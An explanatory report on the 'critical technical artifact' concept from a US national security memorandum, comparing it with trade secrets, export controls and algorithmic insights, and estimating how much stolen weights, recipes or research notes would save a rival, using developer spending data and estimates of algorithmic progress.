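# Critical technical artifacts in AI: what they are and why their transfer lowers the cost of building powerful systems

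## What the term critical technical artifact means

A critical technical artifact (CTA) is a piece of information that would make it much cheaper for an outsider to rebuild, obtain or run a powerful AI model. The standard example is a model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. The term comes from United States national security policy. Joe Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called NSM-25, defined it on 24 October 2024. Donald Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026, and the definitions in its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), include nothing comparable. The term is still useful because it identifies information by the cost it would save somebody else, which neither trade secret law nor export control does.

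Section 7 of NSM-25 defines CTAs as "information, usually specific to a single model or group of related models" that, if anyone other than the developer had it, "would substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using the model's capabilities". Biden wrote that under the methods that dominate the industry today, the weights of a trained system (the file of numbers just mentioned) are CTAs, and "in some cases" so are the associated training data and code. He added that future methods may rely on different CTAs.

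### How developers make a model

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them together with billions of stored numbers called weights, and outputs a prediction. Most of NSM-25's vocabulary comes from a 2023 executive order, which, as quoted by NTIA (a Commerce Department agency), describes weights as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine its output. Engineers design the function's layout, called the architecture, but training sets the weights.

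The three main inputs to training are compute, data and algorithms. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, starts from this division. Compute is the calculation itself, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Data is mostly text. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working model. Better methods get more out of the same number of operations, and researchers express this gain as "effective compute".

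The expensive stage is usually pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The weights start out as random numbers. The model guesses the next token, a program measures how wrong the guess was, and every weight shifts slightly in the direction that would have made the guess better. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, a common rule of thumb puts the bill at six operations per weight per token. So a model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, takes about

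6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but hasn't been prepared for any particular job. In the next stage, post-training, developers might train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or have people judge its answers and adjust the weights towards the answers they prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Post-training often costs far less than pretraining, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that it can still produce large jumps in ability. Each stage produces its own weights, and NTIA distinguishes pretrained weights, weights from intermediate checkpoints saved during training, and the weights of fine-tuned models.

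Running the finished model is called inference. The same rule of thumb gives two operations per weight for each token, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP in the example. Inference would use as much compute as pretraining only after the model had processed 30 trillion tokens. A weight file is worth stealing mainly because whoever holds it can skip the 6 × 10²⁴ operations of pretraining and needs only the much smaller compute to run the model.

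### The definition, phrase by phrase

Because CTAs are information, they don't include other things an AI project needs, such as chips, electricity, money and experienced engineers. What an engineer can write down or explain may be a CTA, however. CTAs have no minimum size, so one could be a single sentence or several hundred gigabytes of data.

The phrase "usually specific to a single model" ties the term to particular systems, but "usually" leaves some room for general techniques. Readers have tended to drop that word. For example, Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024), in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development*, paraphrased the definition for the legal site Lawfare as information specific to one model or group of models, omitting "usually".

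NSM-25 sets no threshold for "substantially lower the costs", no unit of measurement (it could be dollars, FLOP, researchers' time or months of delay) and no baseline for comparison. It also doesn't specify the recipient, except as someone other than the developer. The recipient matters because a weight file saves a great deal for a company with a data centre but very little for a person with a laptop.

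The definition also does not require secrecy. NSM-25 separately defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are widely available, typically because the developer released them. Anyone who downloads such weights still avoids the cost of training, so on a literal reading they are CTAs too. A government can hardly guard weights once they are public, and the drafters presumably had unreleased models in mind, but they did not limit the definition to those models.

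The memorandum doesn't define "recreating," "using" or "attaining," so any reading of them is partly a guess. "Recreating" most naturally means building the model again, for which the training code and data help most. "Using" means running it, which takes little more than the weights. "Attaining" seems to cover people who reach the same abilities by some other route, such as distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's outputs, and the student thereby avoids much of the training that the teacher went through, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide written for Congress. A large enough collection of one model's outputs therefore seems to meet every part of the definition, even though Biden did not name outputs among his examples.

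He also doesn't explain why he qualifies data and code with "in some cases", but the qualifier makes sense under the cost test. A copy of web pages that anyone can download saves its recipient little. Problems that a developer paid specialists to write, or a collection that a team spent months filtering, could save a lot.

### A narrow sense and a broad sense

The definition is harder to interpret alongside the rest of NSM-25. In a paragraph on foreign investment, Biden asked the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews such deals for security risks, to consider whether a transaction would give foreign actors access to a company's private knowledge of "training techniques, algorithmic improvements, hardware advances, CTAs", or anything else it has learned about making and using powerful AI. Listing training techniques and hardware advances separately would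 have been unnecessary if they were already CTAs.

That suggests a narrow sense covering weights, plus whatever data and code belong to a particular model. But the list isn't conclusive evidence, since drafters often name overlapping things to be safe. A few lines earlier, Biden also described CTAs as lowering the costs of recreating, attaining or using "powerful AI capabilities", while section 7 refers to "the model's capabilities". Biden's wording is looser and fits a general technique much better.

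A training recipe is the full set of choices by which a developer trained a particular model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company whose recipe reaches a given level of ability with much less compute than its competitors need, saving hundreds of millions of dollars. The recipe appears to fit section 7, because it belongs to one family of models and would help an outsider recreate them. But it also plainly falls under "training techniques", which the CFIUS paragraph lists alongside CTAs, and NSM-25 does not settle whether a recipe is a CTA. For a chip design, the narrow reading is stronger, because a chip runs any model and the design contains no information about a particular one. Yet a chip design can pass the same cost test as a weight file, by making the hardware for every later model cheaper.

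Parrish and colleagues read the CFIUS paragraph as covering sensitive AI information in general, with CTAs as the most pressing part of it. Biden's text lists the items without ranking them.

This report covers the broad class of artifacts because it is concerned with what a transfer saves. "Artifact" here means any transferable piece of AI technology that saves its recipient cost, including general techniques, recipes and chip designs. "CTA" is used only in the narrow sense of section 7. The narrow term never became standard in American law. Biden's January 2025 executive order on data centres, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), cites NSM-25 but defines "model weight" and not CTAs. California's frontier AI law, as reproduced by CounselStack, also uses "model weights" in its text on theft that leads to death or injury.

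### Trade secrets, controlled technology and algorithmic insights

Three older or neighbouring terms cover some of the same ground, and they sort things by different tests.

Under the U.S. Code (2021), almost any business or technical information, including designs, methods and code, can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't generally know it. This can include an AI company's customer list, which wouldn't teach anyone how to build a model, but not weights the company has published, no matter how much training they save the people who download them.

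Whether technology is export-controlled depends on a list of items. The export rules define technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for tasks such as its repair, according to *Technology Definitions* from DTSA, the Pentagon's technology security office. The rule reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note* controls technology that is "required" for items on the Commerce Control List. These controls therefore don't cover a training technique that halves a rival's costs unless it falls under an entry on the list, and they can cover information that saves a foreign buyer almost nothing.

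The most closely related concept is the algorithmic insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define these insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how" that materially improve AI systems, whether in pretraining, post-training or inference. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public. A recipient can run stolen weights at once, without further research, but gets only one model. A better training method can improve every model the recipient trains from then on, though it provides nothing to run immediately. Someone who has the weights can also work out some of the methods behind them.

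### Four cases

| | CTA (narrow sense) | Trade secret | Controlled technology | Algorithmic insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked weight file | Yes, by name | Yes, until it becomes generally known | Only if a list entry covers it | No |
| Published paper | Doubtful | No | Generally no | No, if the knowledge is general |
| One-sentence idea | Doubtful | Possibly | Only if a list entry covers it | Yes, if new and useful enough |
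| Stolen chip layout | Probably not | Yes, if the owner guarded it | Yes, if the chip is on the list | No |

A leaked weight file is clearly a critical technical artifact. The only complication is that weights are useless without their architecture, so a thief who takes just the weights may also need some of the code. That may be part of why Biden counted code "in some cases".

A published paper can save its readers enormous sums, but a private transfer of it gives the recipient no advantage, because everyone else can read it too. The law mostly follows this logic. According to Berkeley Lab's summary, arms-export rules exclude public-domain information from the technical data they cover. Before publication, the same content can give a recipient an advantage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RLHF as their example. A rival that had learned its core techniques before researchers described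 them publicly could have greatly improved any language model it was able to train, although the techniques alone would not have given it a model to deploy.

An idea that fits in one sentence is harder to classify, and such ideas do exist. One well-known example is the finding that, for a fixed amount of compute, developers had often been making their models too large and should have used more data. Participants in a workshop run by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. An idea like that belongs to no single model, so the narrow definition covers it only because it includes the word "usually". It is an artifact in the broad sense if the saving is real. It may also be a trade secret even when it exists only in someone's head, since the Ninth Circuit's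 jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined* allows for information that an employee has memorised. However, the recipient gets the idea without the experiments behind it, and may have to repeat some of them before risking a large training run on it.

A chip layout is the set of drawings from which a factory makes a chip. It contains nothing about any model, so it probably falls outside section 7, though it fits easily under the "hardware advances" of the CFIUS paragraph. Export rules fit it much better than they fit the other cases, because their definition of technology explicitly mentions computer-aided design files. Of all the artifacts, a layout also takes the most steps to put to use. The USCC explains that many chip companies, including Nvidia, own no factory for their chips and send their designs to a foundry, a contract manufacturer such as Taiwan's TSMC. A thief with the drawings would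 still have to find a foundry able and willing to make the chip.

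## How to measure what an artifact saves

The obvious way to put a number on "substantially lower the costs" is subtraction. Pick one recipient and one goal, such as having a working model of a certain ability, and price the goal twice:

saving = cost without the artifact − cost with the artifact

Each price adds up the same six items:

cost = experiments and failed runs + staff + data + final training run + serving + time

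Experiments and failed runs cover the compute a developer uses to find out what works, including abandoned training runs. The final training run produces the released weights. Serving means inference for the model's users. Data covers buying, writing and filtering training material.

Time saved is hard to add to the other savings because it isn't measured in dollars. Analysts can report it in months or convert it to dollars, but its dollar value will differ between recipients. A company losing customers to a rival would pay a lot to catch up three months sooner, while a university group probably wouldn't. Developers can also buy time by renting more chips and running experiments in parallel. Counting both the cost of those extra chips and the months they save would count the same saving twice.

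It is tempting to use the original developer's spending as the "cost without the artifact", but that is usually too high. The recipient would take the cheapest route open to it, which might be rediscovering the method, licensing it, downloading an open-weight model that is nearly as good, or waiting for somebody to publish. This caps the saving. Suppose a rival would have found the same method within six months, after spending $20m on the search, and that having the method is worth $10m a month to it. Stealing the method then saves the rival at most

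$20m + 6 × $10m = $80m,

even if the inventor spent $500m. The cost with the artifact isn't zero either, because the recipient has to check that the thing works and fit it to its own chips and software.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer spends $600m on experiments, $300m on staff and $100m on the final run, or $1,000m in all. (All figures in this example are invented.) A rival would have to spend the same if it started from scratch. If it obtains the recipe, it can skip 80% of the experiments and avoid half the staff cost, but it still has to do the final run.

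| Cost to the rival | With nothing | With the recipe | With the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments and failed runs | $600m | $120m | $0 |
| Staff | $300m | $150m | $0 |
| Final training run | $100m | $100m | $0 |
| Total before serving | $1,000m | $370m | $0 |

The recipe saves $630m, or 63%. The weights save all $1,000m and leave only the cost of running the model. The table omits this serving cost, which is the same in every column if the rival wants the same number of users. It also omits the cost of data, for simplicity. The zero for staff in the last column is slightly too low, since somebody has to set the model up.

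Even a recipe that removed every experiment and every salary would save the rival at most $900m, and the rival would still have to pay $100m for the final run. A company with only the recipe would also have to wait for its own training run to finish. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days.

The result also depends heavily on the assumptions that the recipe removes 80% of the experiments and half of the staff cost. If it removed only 40% of the experiments and a quarter of the staff cost, the total would be $685m and the saving would fall to $315m.

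The saving also depends on who receives the recipe. A close competitor that has already worked out most of the same things might need only another $100m of experiments and $100m of staff time before its own $100m final run. The recipe cuts its bill from $300m to $170m, saving it $130m instead of $630m. A company with $50m can't afford the final run even with the recipe, so it saves nothing by trying to use it. It could still sell the recipe to a richer buyer, a possibility that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues raise, or use part of it to fix one weakness in a smaller system.

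A company with $400m saves $630m on paper, but it never had $1,000m to spend. The recipe lets it build a model that it otherwise couldn't. For a government worried about who has powerful AI, that change probably matters more than the size of the saving, and even a small saving can be enough if the recipient could already almost afford the model.

"Substantially" also means different things in dollars and in percentages. Saving $30m would transform a project with a $50m budget, but a company that spends billions a year on research would hardly notice it. It therefore makes sense to give both figures and name the recipient.

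### What developers actually spend

Real developers do seem to spend much more on finding out what works than on final runs. The best public comparison is Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Epoch AI, 2026), which adds two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, to an earlier estimate for OpenAI. Both companies had to publish their finances to list their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

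| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5bn | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% |

In the invented example, the final run takes $100m of the $700m spent on compute, or about 14%, which is within this range.

The company accounts give total spending on research compute but not the cost of each run. Denain and Wu mostly worked that out from estimates of the operations used:

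cost of a run = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that the developer achieves. For pretraining, they assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Their standard chip, Nvidia's H800, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, training the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP model from the previous section on H800s takes about 6.7 million chip-hours and costs about $13m. At the extremes of the two ranges, it costs $7m or $34m, so estimates of this kind can easily be off by a factor of two.

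Some of the inputs are less certain than that. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose run cost between $5m and $51m by Denain and Wu's estimate. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%. The OpenAI figure rests on financial documents the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. According to Epoch AI, press reports of those documents gave $3bn for training compute and $1bn for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch guessed that this meant two years, so it counted $2bn of research compute for 2024.

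An outsider with OpenAI's recipes could have avoided at most 90% of OpenAI's compute bill, and the real figure is lower by an unknown amount. That 90% includes experiments for models that OpenAI hadn't yet built, models it never released, and synthetic data, which is training material that other models write. A recipe can specify a certain kind of synthetic data, but the recipient still has to pay to generate it unless the data comes too. Denain and Wu also point out that they measured dollars, not operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the money.

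If followers can learn from leaders, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their budget on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to tell whether it holds.

Experiments are expensive partly because developers have to check that a method still works as models get larger, which Epoch AI notes often takes a lot of compute. Leaving out experiments can reverse a comparison between models. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 likely took more compute to develop when experiments are included, because it expected OpenAI's spending on research compute to grow from about $5bn in 2024 to about $9bn in 2025.

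Staff costs are harder to find. In Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $142m on research compute and $48m on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183m and $72m in the first half of the year. Staff made up 25% of this combined spending at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, close to the 30% in the invented example, although the staff figures presumably include salespeople and others whose work a recipe wouldn't replace. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports and couldn't separate staff costs from other expenses.

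The newest accounts come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95bn in the first half of 2026, including $2.38bn for serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. After subtracting an allowance for free users, the outlet estimated that at least $5.93bn went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides that sum, so outsiders can't tell what share went on final training runs. Serving customers took 27% of the compute bill, down from as much as 44% a year earlier.

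### Why a saving needs a date

All these costs are growing fast. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says the cost of the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, a range that seems to come from research published in 2024. The compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown faster, by about five times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Cheaper computation probably explains most of the gap between the two rates.

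Company budgets follow a similar pattern, though they include the cost of serving models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent $433m on compute in 2023 and nearly $10bn in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has committed to about $50bn of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's total R&D spending, which covers more than compute, rose from $7.81bn in 2024 to $19.18bn in 2025, according to leaked documents described in Jacobs's TechSpot article *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*.

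Growth like this makes a fixed percentage saving worth more dollars every year, provided the artifact still works on newer models. If the cost of a leading model doubles each year and the invented recipe loses half its usefulness each year, the recipe saves 63% of $1,000m now and 31.5% of $2,000m next year, which is $630m both times. If costs grow 3.5 times a year instead, the weaker recipe saves about $1,100m in its second year. Stolen weights, by contrast, are still the same model a year later, and by then the recipient may be able to download an equally good one for free.

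### The DeepSeek-V3 dispute

The best-known argument about the cost of a model is largely about which of the six items to count. In the technical report for its DeepSeek-V3 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek put the compute for the final run at $5.6m. At $2 an hour that buys 2.8 million chip-hours. Many people took it as the price of building a model that could compete with the leading American ones. But the report also said, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, that the figure excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one ingredient of a recipe to measure what it contributes.)

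Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast this with a January 2025 estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had spent well over $500m on hardware, with total capital spending on servers of around $1.6bn. These figures measure something different from the $5.6m, so they don't refute it. A company uses its servers for years, to build many models and to serve customers. Attributing their full cost to DeepSeek-V3 would be as misleading as leaving out the cost of its research.

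The cost of developing DeepSeek-V3 alone isn't public, so any figure between the two is a guess. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies in Denain and Wu's table, the $5.6m run would imply roughly $25m to $58m of research compute, plus staff costs. That guess could be badly wrong, since the shares cover a year of each company's work and DeepSeek may divide its spending quite differently. Still, it shows how developing a model can cost much more than its final run.

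The $5.6m belongs in the cost *with* DeepSeek's recipe, because it is roughly what a skilled company with similar chips would pay for the run if it copied everything correctly the first time. The research that led up to the run belongs in the cost *without* the recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not keep the two separate in their main text, where they write that DeepSeek trained its models with "an order of magnitude less compute and budget" than leading American ones. That is plausible for the run, but their footnote gives good reason not to extend it to the whole programme.

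### Value and ease of theft

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't try to estimate what any particular theft would be worth. They leave that judgement to each developer and offer six properties of an algorithmic insight to help with it. They attach four of the properties to how easily the insight can leak:

- **Complexity.** A person can memorise a trick that fits in a few sentences. A training system that runs to tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to carry away.
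- **Access.** The more employees and contractors need an insight for their work, the more people a spy can approach.
- **Medium.** The same recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in its developers' memories, and each form is open to a different kind of theft.
- **Observability.** Outsiders can sometimes infer a method from a product's answers or its speed, while some training tricks leave no visible trace.

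The other two properties affect how much the insight is worth to whoever gets it. *Transferability* is how well it carries over to other models, chips and tasks. *Shelf life* is how long it gives an advantage before a better method replaces it or other people discover it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this can be weeks or years. In the subtraction, transferability determines how many future costs the insight reduces, and shelf life determines how soon the cost without it falls to the cost with it.

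The division isn't quite that clean, because observability should also affect value. If competitors can work out a method by using the product, their cost without stealing it is already low, so theft saves them little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) as an example of something outsiders noticed easily. Complexity can also make a huge training system both hard to steal and more valuable, because having it saves the recipient the work of writing one.

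They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. This is a problem for anyone who wants to protect only the large, obvious files, because ranking artifacts by size would put them in the wrong order.

### Failed experiments and bare news

Two odd cases test the measure well because neither contains a working method. There doesn't seem to be published data on either, so the numbers here are also invented.

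A record of failed experiments saves a rival the cost of tests it would otherwise run. Suppose a rival has ten ideas for fixing a problem and knows that exactly one will work. Each costs $10m to test, so testing them in random order will take 5.5 tests on average, or $55m. If the rival obtains another company's notes, which rule out six of the ideas, it will need 2.5 tests on average, or $25m, so the notes save it $30m. Notes that ruled out nine would save it $45m, as much as being told the answer.

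So a list of failures can pass the cost test, even though nobody could build anything from the list alone. The saving shrinks if the rival would never have tried those ideas, and it can turn negative if the notes are misleading. An idea that failed on a small model, or because of a bug, might have worked for the rival, and after reading the notes the rival would drop the one idea it needed. Failures also leave almost no trace in a finished product, so competitors can't easily recover them by studying it.

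The bare news that something works contains even less. Denain and Wu list it among the ways a follower might catch up: companies "simply learn that something is possible" and concentrate their efforts accordingly. Suppose a company is considering a $100m research programme that it thinks has a 20% chance of success, and success would be worth $300m. The expected return is $60m, so it doesn't start. Then it hears that a competitor has succeeded, and raises its estimate to 80%. The expected return is now $240m, so the programme looks well worth funding. The work still costs $100m, but the average spending per success across many such bets falls from $500m to $125m.

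Under the cost test alone, one sentence of news could therefore count as an artifact, which seems absurd when companies announce such news in press releases. The cap on savings solves most of this problem. A developer can't sell a new kind of model without revealing that it works, so the rival would have learned this for free on launch day. A spy who reports it six months early saves the rival only what it would have wasted in those six months, plus the value of the head start.

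## Algorithmic improvements as a substitute for compute

Algorithmic insights are among the few artifacts whose savings researchers have tried to measure with real data. They usually express the value of a better method as a multiple of compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is measured relative to a baseline, such as the methods of 2020, whose efficiency is set to 1. If a developer's methods are four times as efficient as the baseline, a training run that uses 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A rival using the baseline methods would need four times as many chips, or four times as long, to train an equally good model, unless it obtained the better methods.

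How well those methods substitute for chips depends on how fast methods improve and how much of the improvement stays secret. It also depends, probably more than researchers used to think, on how much compute the recipient already has.

### How researchers estimate efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and tracking how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. If a score that took 10²⁴ FLOP one year takes 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP the next, efficiency has risen fourfold.

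In an early study of this kind, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 open-source image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, now took 44 times less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. This meant that efficiency had doubled every 16 months. But the measured gain depends on the level of performance chosen. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so newer methods seem to have contributed little. If the target is hard, the old methods might need an impractical amount of compute, and nearly all the progress is attributed to the newer ones.

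The usual starting point for language models is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. Their measure of performance was loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. They began with a known scaling law, a formula that relates loss to the size of the model and its training data:

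L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" versions that grow exponentially with publication date, as if each year's better methods made the model and its dataset larger. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two growth rates.

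"Algorithmic progress in language models" gives a central estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means compute efficiency grows about 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3, which people usually round to threefold. The paper tests around 90 versions of its formula, and pooling the best ten gives a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

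Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that better methods had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues were wary of this figure. Their data showed no gain as large as 10,000-fold, and they warned that recent innovations might do little for models much smaller than today's. They also couldn't separate better algorithms from better training data, so "algorithmic progress" includes both in their work and in most of this literature.

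### Why later estimates are higher

Two papers from December 2025 put the rate well above threefold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale of capability. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

where k is how much capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the methods. For the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. They estimated k at 0.168, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

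The least reliable input is k, which is estimated from just 12 models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The Llama 2 models imply a rate of about 4 a year and the Llama 3.1 models about 20. A low k makes extra compute look ineffective, so the formula attributes most of the progress to better methods. Allowing for this uncertainty, Ho and Denain's team put the range at 1 to 50. When they tracked the models with the best methods for their date instead of the most capable models, they got about 9.

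The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by capability and, in each group, drew a line through the models that had set a new low for compute. A weighted average of the slopes gives 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60, and the median gives 16-fold. After considering other evidence, his overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

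| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 231 models, 2012–2023, pretraining only | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 179 models, scaled using 12 Llama models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI (2025) | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 57-fold | 2 to 200 around a judgement of 20 |

Each line behind the MIRI estimate is fitted to only two to eight models, and the slopes range from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. Scher gives an example of what can go wrong. Grok 3 was the first model in his data to reach one of the levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. The gap arose because Grok's developer had used a lot of compute, rather than because algorithms had improved that much in a week. A commenter argued that Grok 3 and the largest Llama model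 accounted for the whole result. Scher left both out and still got an average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the objection. The commenter still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. But their forecasts were much closer than the argument suggested. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold in a year, and the commenter predicted about 13-fold.

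The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. Ho and Besiroglu's team looked only at pretraining, while the 2025 estimates include some gains from post-training. Scher also distinguishes catch-up, which is how quickly others become able to reach an existing level with less compute, from progress at the frontier, which is how much better methods help the leading developers go further. Followers can train on an older model's outputs, and estimates of training compute usually count only the new model's own run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency depends on someone having already trained the teacher.

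For pricing a stolen method, I'd expect the lower estimates to be the better guide.

Followers catch up without any theft, through published papers, distillation and their own research. A catch-up rate of 20-fold a year therefore mostly measures how quickly the cost of building a system without the artifact falls.

The rest of the disagreement comes from limited data and strong assumptions. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. The 2024 formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI, whose researchers helped write that paper, reports Parker Whitfill's argument that this assumption could badly bias the result, and that the true rate might be up to nine times slower. Epoch AI's author estimates about a 10-fold improvement a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval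 of 2 to 50, and says the estimate might change from one day to the next.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that agree more closely: the halving time of about eight months, a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold rate calculated from the falling price of using models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the price-based rate concerns inference rather than training.

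### How much of the gain appears only at large scale

All these estimates treat efficiency as a single number that applies to everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by trying to rebuild the 22,000-fold gain from its parts.

One study began with ablations on a small transformer, replacing modern components, such as the method for tracking word order or the rule for adjusting the weights, with older ones and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM (the leading kind of language model before it), reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate results gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

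Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested: a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. That brings the total to about 76, while the historical gain of 22,000 is 290 times larger. Measured in logarithms, which are a fairer way to split up a product, the ablations reproduce about a fifth of the historical gain, and all the improvements together reproduce a little over two-fifths.

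Their explanation for the rest is that some improvements get bigger with scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to each family:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated unavoidable loss. The exponent α is 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for an early transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. The two transformers' exponents are nearly the same, so the changes between them help by about the same factor at any scale. The LSTM's curve is flatter, so it falls further behind as compute grows. The modern transformer is 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss both reach easily, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss.

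Setting the curves equal shows how fast the advantage grows. The compute an LSTM would need to match an early transformer, divided by what the transformer used, is proportional to

C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.33

So a developer with ten times as much compute gets about 2.1 times as large a multiplier from the same discovery.

The other scale-dependent improvement is the one-sentence idea from earlier, to train smaller models on more data. Researchers call this the move from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling, after the earlier paper's lead author and the later paper's model. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the gain, which is about 1.2-fold for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7-fold for 1.3 × 10²² and 7-fold for 10²³. A university group would therefore have gained little from learning the idea, while a large company would have saved most of its compute. These values assume that a developer had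 been following the older advice exactly, which is uncertain for many real models. Ho and Besiroglu's team calculated a smaller gain, 2- to 4-fold, for leading models.

Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, the efficiency gains are 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with transformers, 3.7-fold from better balancing data and model size, and 2.6-fold from everything else. Multiplied together, they give a total gain of roughly 3,360-fold. The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

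The exact figures are uncertain. The LSTM experiments stop at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI called heroic when discussing an earlier version of the paper. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% moves the total to anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Better tuning might also improve the LSTMs, since few people have studied how to scale them.

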